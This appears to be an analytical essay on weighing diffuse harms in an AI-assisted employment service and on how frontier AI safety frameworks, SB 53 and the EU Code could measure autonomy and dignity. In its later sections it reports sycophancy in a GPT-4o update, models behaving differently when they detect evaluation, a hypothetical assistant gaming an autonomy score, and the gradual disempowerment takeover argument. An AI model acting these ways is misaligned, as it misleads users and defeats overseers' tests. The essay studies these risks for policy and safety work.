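Appeals to equality don't settle whether to save the larger group, either. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) likens saving the larger group to majority voting, and Taurek's view to a rule that gives every voter a veto. Both rules treat people as equals, because the result never depends on who holds which preference.

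### Counting only claims that can compete

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, takes a middle position. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count, giving stronger ones more weight.

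Voorhoeve tests whether many smaller losses can together outweigh a larger one by asking whether a person could permissibly prevent their own smaller loss instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own money to prevent it instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

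In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9 percent gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2 percent thought that neither harm could ever outweigh a death, and 4.1 percent thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the respondents weren't representative.

Oddly, the view implies that adding an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose a lost finger can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. If the choice is between saving 1,000 people from paraplegia and saving a billion people's fingers, it may be right to save the fingers. Once it also becomes possible to save one person's life, the fingers no longer count, and the decision-maker should prevent the paraplegias. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise, which can rule out some options even when the person has a good enough reason not to keep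 it. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that the view leads to choices that go round in a circle, and that Voorhoeve's defence doesn't solve the problem.

For the employment service, much depends on who gets the $250 million. Suppose each jobseeker considers their slight loss of autonomy as bad as losing $50. If 50 million taxpayers share the money equally, each gets $5, so no taxpayer gains as much as a jobseeker loses. If the service instead spends the money on hospitals, the jobseekers' losses may have to be weighed against somebody's life.

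| View | Jobseekers against taxpayers | Jobseekers against a dying patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Add up everything** | Taxpayers win, by $250 million to $50 million | Enough jobseekers can win |
| **Compare individuals** | Jobseekers win, by $50 to $5 | The patient wins |
| **Add only claims that can compete** | Depends on whether $5 can compete with $50; if so, taxpayers win | The patient wins |

Refusing to add therefore protects jobseekers when the benefits are also small and widely spread, but not when the savings would prevent a grave harm. An assessor who reports only the total saving leaves out information needed to apply two of the three views.

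### Choosing without a common unit

Some methods can narrow the choice without converting every loss into one unit.

One option **dominates** another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. In Chang's example, which scores two people's wellbeing, dominance can't rank 10 and 9 against 9 and 10, but 10 and 10 beats both. Dominance is useful for discarding bad versions of a design. If hiding the appeals form saves no money and helps nobody, the service can reject that version of design A without deciding what an appeal is worth.

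Amartya Sen argued that an incomplete ranking, or partial ordering, can still be useful. The assessor collects the weights that different people can reasonably defend and keeps only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Sen would then allow any option that isn't ranked below another. He illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide which of two haystacks was better, even though either was better than starving.

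The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a danger in allowing any switch to an option that isn't clearly worse. A person could leave a musical career for a legal one that isn't clearly worse, then leave that for a musical career slightly worse than the first. Each switch looks defensible, but the person ends up worse off than at the start. A service that revises its AI every year could get worse in the same way, so it should compare each new version with all earlier versions, not just the current one.

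The service could set a threshold, such as refusing any design in which nothing a jobseeker says can change a decision, however much that design would save. But among a million jobseekers, someone will be treated intolerably under every design, including C. Banning any intolerable outcome would therefore rule out every design, so the threshold should apply to the rules of the service or to the share of people harmed.

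### Scoring the three designs

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* scores each option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose a panel of officials, caseworkers and jobseekers gives these scores out of 10, where higher is better:

| | Savings | Autonomy | Dignity | Work | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design A** | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
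| **Design B** | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.67 |
| **Design C** | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

No design dominates. A is best on savings, B on autonomy, and C on dignity and work. Let *w* be the weight on savings, and let the other three criteria share the rest equally:

total = w × savings + (1 − w) × average of the other three

This gives 3 + 6w for A, 6.67 − 0.67w for B and 7 − 6w for C. B beats C when w is above about 0.06, and beats A when w is below 0.55. A finance minister who gives savings half the weight and a union that gives them a tenth would both choose B. Sharing the remaining weight equally is also a judgment, but when w is between 0.17 and 0.5, B scores highest however the rest is divided.

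If everyone accepts the scores, they can agree on B without agreeing about how much dignity matters, but they can't entirely avoid an exchange rate. Suppose the savings scale has equal steps from 1 for no saving to 9 for $250 million, which makes each point worth about $31 million. Moving from B to A gains three points on savings, worth $94 million, and loses 11 points on the other criteria, so A is better only if each of those points is worth less than about $8.5 million. Moving from B to C costs $156 million and gains a net total of one point on the other criteria, so C is better only if that point is worth more than $156 million. People don't have to name an exact price to choose a design, but their choice implies a range of prices.

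The scores deserve more scrutiny than the weights. On the same scale, B's savings score of 6 represents $156 million. B keeps all the caseworkers, so it could save that much only if the AI freed more than 60 percent of their time for other useful work. If the AI freed an eighth of their time, the saving would be $31 million and the score would be 2. B would then win only when w was between 0.25 and 0.34, and with equal weights on all four criteria it would tie with C.

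The other scores are less certain, because the steps between them may be unequal and relabelling ordinal scores can reverse a ranking. The panel may also count one loss twice. For example, the lack of a human hearing could lower design A's scores for both autonomy and dignity, giving hearings more weight than anyone intended. The panel should therefore write down what each score means and which facts would change it.

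### What scores do to institutions

Some sociologists think scoring does damage even when the arithmetic is right. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued that turning different qualities into a common metric changes what people pay attention to, and can make whatever has no number seem irrelevant.

Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes a proposed Arizona dam that would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Federal planners included the effects on residents in a formal comparison of the options. The Yavapai, who had refused to sell, objected to treating their land as one value to trade off against others. The comparison distorted their concerns, but it also helped to defeat the dam.

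Scores can also change what institutions do. Espeland and Michael Sauder found that American law schools responded to rankings by trying to improve the figures the rankings used, and that some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rates.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found similar problems with human rights indicators in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). Indicators tend to rely on existing data, and the experts who design them often work far from the people they describe. The US State Department grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking. It is easier to count prosecutions than to measure whether victims are safer, so a government can improve its grade without helping victims much. An employment service that counted hearings could likewise hold thousands of five-minute hearings that changed nothing. Merry thought indicators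 should be used alongside detailed local knowledge, not abolished.

The main reply is that decision-makers often treat an unmeasured loss as zero. When American regulators set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006, they put dollar values on many of the effects but none on lower carbon emissions, because estimates of that benefit varied widely. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2007 and held that the value was "certainly not zero".

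Leaving a loss out does most harm when a ministry is choosing a design, while scores are more likely to distort behaviour once they become targets. The service could therefore use the scores to choose a design but not to judge its offices afterwards. When it is unsure of a score, it can test a range of values instead of leaving the criterion out. Varying design A's autonomy score from 2 to 5, for example, moves the weight on savings at which A overtakes B only from 0.59 to 0.53. If the panel can't agree on any score, break-even analysis offers a similar check.

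## Using these measures to evaluate frontier AI models

The employment service can choose a design with its own jobseekers in mind. The company that built the model behind designs A and B had to decide earlier whether to release the model at all, for millions of users it knew little about. If the company could measure effects on autonomy, dignity or work before release, that one decision could protect people in every service that uses the model. Developers already have procedures for delaying or stopping a release, but designed them for other harms.

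### What developers assess now

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compared the frameworks of twelve developers in February. Most focused on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or conducts research without supervision. Three developers (Google, NVIDIA and G42) listed manipulation, and two (NVIDIA and Cohere) listed unlawful discrimination.

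Some of these frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer relies on numbered safety levels and instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower "tracked" levels in April for risks that are significant but not severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was under revision by August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision followed signs that OpenAI's Astra model was close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to comply with laws in California and the EU.

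| Framework | Risks covered | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | At "High", no release without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; manipulation has no defined levels |
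| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Stronger protections and published risk reports |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | At a critical level, a documented safety argument before outside release |
| NVIDIA, as of February | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | At the top level, approval by an independent committee |
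| Cohere, as of February | Malicious use, harm in ordinary use such as illegal discrimination | Further protections suited to the particular use |

Anthropic also has a separate compliance document that covers harmful manipulation, according to its Transparency Hub. With these legal documents included, at least five of the twelve developers now list manipulation.

Manipulation is the listed risk closest to a loss of autonomy, but the definitions are narrow. A model reaches Google's critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. Google classifies this as misuse, which means someone must deliberately use the model against other people. The definition therefore excludes the harm done when an assistant flatters a contented user into false beliefs without anyone intending it.

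The companies also disagree about when to test for it. OpenAI considers many of these risks better suited to monitoring after release than to tests beforehand. Google calls its critical level exploratory, but one of its representatives described new tests with human participants in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Both approaches make sense, because developers can run experiments before release to measure how far a model shifts people's opinions, but they need monitoring to learn whether someone is using it to interfere in an election.

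Developers can't reasonably reject a measure of autonomy just because it lacks precise units, since most of their existing thresholds are descriptions in words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI's indicators were mainly qualitative, with no clear link to specific tests. Bengio and colleagues note that safety frameworks for AI, unlike those for aviation and nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds. Anthropic is a partial exception, since one of its signs that AI is automating research is two years' worth of normal progress in a single year.

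OpenAI's rule for choosing which capabilities to track is a harder obstacle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger a capability poses has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow loss of autonomy could meet the last condition if people could never recover from it. But a danger has to be measurable before OpenAI will track it, and companies have little reason to develop measures for a risk they don't track.

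### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

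OpenAI uses the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its Frontier Governance Framework. In its Preparedness Framework, the threshold for "severe harm" is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Better measurement wouldn't bring design A under SB 53. The earlier wellbeing calculation put jobseekers' loss at up to £800 million, or $1.04 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Even that loss wouldn't count, because it isn't damage to property and comes from a million separate decisions. This limit is defensible in a law about catastrophes, but it means a company can comply fully without learning anything about the three losses.

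### The dispute over the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Signatories with the most capable models must identify "systemic" risks, set criteria for accepting them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

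The Code lists five types of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. An example framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes all five. But the Code specifies only four risks that signatories must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks of the five types, but each company judges for itself whether its model poses any.

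The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil-society groups such as the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that this made protecting fundamental rights optional, although the AI Act names those rights alongside safety. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission.

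The drafters based their choice on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination often doesn't depend on those capabilities. For example, Austria's employment service used a simple statistical model that scored women lower than men.

This is a good reason not to blame frontier models for every biased decision, but the Act's definition also refers to a model's reach. If thousands of employers and public services use the same model, a small bias in it can affect the same people wherever they apply. More capable models may also be better at persuading people, which would make some losses of autonomy specific to advanced capabilities, as the drafters required.

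Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on rights, but they can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may never examine those effects, which leaves a gap between the rules for organisations that use AI and the rules for developers.

### What published reports already test

Some reports on individual models cover parts of autonomy. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 report with tests of whether the model encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance, and said it would add such tests to its standard safety testing. A month later, Google reported that it had assessed Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Anthropic studies discriminatory answers and the emotional effects of AI, but outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

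These tests measure particular behaviours. None of the three companies uses them to judge, for each of people's rights, how grave an interference would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

Such behaviour can still change a decision about a release, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. After an update, the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it went ahead. The experts' impression turned out to be better evidence than the test and trial results, and OpenAI had no rule for what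 to do when the two conflicted.

### Four tests for a measure

A measure can affect a release decision if it passes four tests:

1. The developer can take it before release.
2. The developer can trace the effect to the model, and not to the user, the service or the economy.
3. The result changes when the developer changes the model.
4. The developer has decided in advance what to do about a bad result.

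Tests of hacking ability pass all four. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, where OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards.

The instruments from earlier sections do less well:

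| Instrument | Before release? | Traceable to the model? | Changes with the model? | Tied to an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks of agency or flourishing** | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days | Not in the main frameworks |
| **Short randomised trials with questionnaires** | Yes, given a few weeks | Yes | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Not in the main frameworks |
| **Classifiers that search conversations** | Only with test users | Yes, if users are assigned at random | Yes | Not in the main frameworks |
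| **Tests of what people can do without AI** | Rarely, since skills fade slowly | With a comparison group | Slowly | An employer could set a rule |
| **Surveys of meaningful work** | No | With comparison workplaces | Slowly | An employer could set a rule |
| **Capability indices** | No | Rarely, since the service's rules matter too | Only where the model causes the loss | The service could set a rule |
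| **QALYs and WELLBYs** | As a forecast | Only with very large trials | Rarely | In public budgets, not model releases |
| **Human rights impact assessment** | As a forecast | Partly, since it depends on use | If the assessor repeats it | A duty to report, with no severity limit |

Only benchmarks and short trials clearly pass the first three tests. They fail the fourth, but a company could fix that now, with the same instruments, by adopting a rule against releasing a model that leaves people feeling clearly less in control than the previous version does. With 700 people using each version for three weeks, a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in felt autonomy. That could be enough to stop a model that was much worse than the last, but it wouldn't rule out smaller effects, which could still matter across a billion users.

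Smaller effects are easier to find after release. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a random 1 percent of users and runs Sharma and colleagues' classifier on their conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations. Detecting a rise to 0.1 percent would take about 240,000 conversations with each model, and somewhat more if some users had several conversations. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would collect a million from that 1 percent in a day. The classifier's false alarms would matter little if they were equally common with both models. If the rate rose, the developer could withdraw the new model before the other 99 percent of users received it.

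Skills and meaningful work take months to change, so they suit monitoring by employers and governments. Capability indices, rights assessments and money values are most useful to whoever decides how to deploy the model. The United Nations panel of scientists concluded in July 2026 that evaluations should cover the deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, not just the model. It cites research in which further training made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive and instructions added another 27 percent. A developer's test of one version may therefore reveal little about the version a customer sets up.

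The employment service could run its own release tests whenever its supplier updates the model. Suppose the current model takes account of a relevant personal fact in 400 of the service's 500 pairs of files, and the new one does so in only 350. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, so the service could keep the current model until the supplier fixed the problem. The supplier's benchmarks might not reveal the problem, because they don't include jobseekers' files.

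### From individual effects to social ones

Even perfect measurements of individual conversations wouldn't show how they affect society when everybody has them. Suppose 90 percent of the 10,000 people who take a care course each year find work, so an AI recommends the course to 60,000 jobseekers, each of whom is suited to it and free to refuse. If there are only 15,000 vacancies, at most a quarter of them can get one. An expert grading any one of these conversations would still find nothing wrong with the advice.

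Harm can also arise because people respond to one another. If most applicants use an AI to write their letters, employers may stop reading letters, and those who wrote their own lose a way to be heard. Each official who approves the AI's drafts without reading them may make it harder for a colleague to justify spending an hour on a file. In both cases, the effect on one person depends on how many others use the AI. An experiment that gives the AI to a few thousand people scattered across a country can't detect this. Researchers would need to introduce it to whole towns or offices at different times and compare them.

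Evidence of this kind is scarce. The United Nations panel found that the effects of individual conversations on outcomes such as civic participation and social cohesion remain poorly understood. Existing evidence consists of snapshots, such as case studies and engagement figures, which don't capture "the cumulative trajectory". Sharma and colleagues' comparison over a year goes slightly beyond a snapshot, but it covered only one company's users.

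### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe where such a trajectory could lead. Many accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a system that seizes power suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through many small changes, with no seizure of power. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
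2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and competition will push organisations to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less will do less for them.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good.

For the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that fund themselves with oil. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Norway, the obvious counterexample, remains democratic despite vast oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example suggests that such institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, but not that they would develop under those conditions.

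One objection to the second premise is that people may prefer human teachers and nurses, and that laws can reserve some decisions for humans. But a firm that keeps human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that forbids automation may fall behind its rivals.

Pensioners are a problem for the third premise because they do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. Their influence comes from voting, and from the risk of disobedience that governments face if they ignore votes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this check could weaken too. A ruler who orders an illegal crackdown today needs thousands of police officers and officials to obey, but would need far fewer if the police and administration were automated.

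The fourth premise describes a spiral in which companies that gain wealth from AI use it to shape politics and culture, which then favour more automation. Feedback can also slow automation, because workers who lose their jobs may vote for parties that restrict AI, provided their votes still count.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. If everyone had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them of what was happening and help them organise. But it wouldn't remove competitive pressure. An AI that faithfully advised one company might still recommend replacing its staff, because the company would lose out if it alone held back.

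The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gave each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, which would still be alarming for an irreversible loss. An assessor can also find harm without accepting the whole argument. If institutions became less responsive for twenty years and then recovered, the damage would be societal harm in Smuha's sense.

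Different steps need different indicators. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for instance, AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. The table adds others.

| Step | What governments could track | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions depend on people** | The share of public revenue that comes from taxing work | Tax reforms also change it |
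| **AI replaces people** | The share of national income that goes to workers | Trade and market power also affect it |
| **Institutions respond less** | How often appeals and public consultations change a decision | Better first decisions also leave less to change |
| **Losses reinforce each other** | Whether places with the largest losses of work later lose political influence | There are few cases and many possible causes |
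| **People can't recover control** | Whether an office can still work for a week without AI | Staff may prepare for the exercise |

These indicators would be convincing only if several moved together for years. Changes in them can't be traced to a particular model, so they belong in national statistics rather than a company's release test. The last indicator can still guide a single organisation. If the employment service switched off the AI for a week and its caseworkers could no longer decide cases, it would know that returning to design C had become much harder.

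Slow change is also a problem when developers compare their models with those already on the market. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable models with fewer protections are already available. This is reasonable for a weapons recipe that anyone can get elsewhere, but for flattery or dependence it could let every company release a model slightly worse than its rivals' last one, with each release adding little harm by itself. Comparing each model with a fixed standard would avoid this.

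### Training to the metric

Once a score affects whether a company can sell its product, the company has a reason to raise the score by any means available. An assistant tested on whether it leaves important decisions to users could learn to add "the decision is yours" after pressing them towards one option. This would raise its score without giving users any more control.

A company can also inflate a score without training the model on the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of 27 equally good models will score about 4 points too high on average. A developer should therefore have to report how many versions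 it tested.

Test results can also be unreliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in ordinary use. This is a serious problem for benchmarks with invented users, whose messages may be easy to detect. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and change them often, but comparing benchmark scores with effects on real users is a better check. If a model's score on a benchmark of agency rises from 60 to 80 but a randomised trial finds no change in how well users understand their options, the developer has probably improved little beyond the score.

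Developers also evaluate their own models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes as a gain in transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outsiders are getting more access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Alignment assessments can cover flattery and manipulation, so these assessors could look at some losses of autonomy. Judging dignity or the value of work would require other expertise, and the people affected, such as jobseekers and caseworkers, should have a say in what counts as a bad result.

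A good score can also distract from a bad one. Suppose a company rates its model from 0 to 100 in ten areas and publishes the average. If the model scores 95 in nine areas, including wellbeing and respect for users, and 20 on resistance to helping with biological weapons, the average is 87.5, and readers might conclude that the model is safe. A company should never let a high score for one kind of harm offset a failure on another, and the simplest way to prevent this is not to average the scores.

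### Would softer measures weaken the harder ones?

Some people who work on catastrophic risks would go further and keep measures of autonomy, dignity and work out of safety frameworks altogether. Evaluators, computing power and executives' attention are limited. Safeguards are also expensive, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A framework that covers every harm might also lose its authority, because developers who often override vague warnings about dignity may get used to overriding warnings in general.

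Several organisations have narrowed the range of risks they cover. Anthropic limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and addresses other harms through its usage rules and research. Its June 2026 proposal for legislation focuses developers' duties on four categories of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced capabilities. But it kept sections on labour markets and human autonomy, so Bengio and colleagues evidently count these among such risks.

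The worry is a good argument against one long list with a single score, but a weaker one against a separate assessment with its own staff, budget and rules. A company could require a safety case for weapons and, independently, a three-week trial for effects on users. If the model failed the trial, the company might retrain it or limit its release without changing any threshold for weapons. The cost would also be modest for a large developer. Paying each of the 1,400 participants $200 would total $280,000.

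The two kinds of risk also overlap. Developers increasingly rely on AI to write code and help with research, and people have to judge whether that work is safe. If reviewers lose the skill or confidence to disagree with the AI, their work becomes less meaningful and the developer loses a safeguard against catastrophe. The UN panel notes that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. One way to start would be the employment service's test with faulty drafts, which a developer could adapt to the code its engineers approve.
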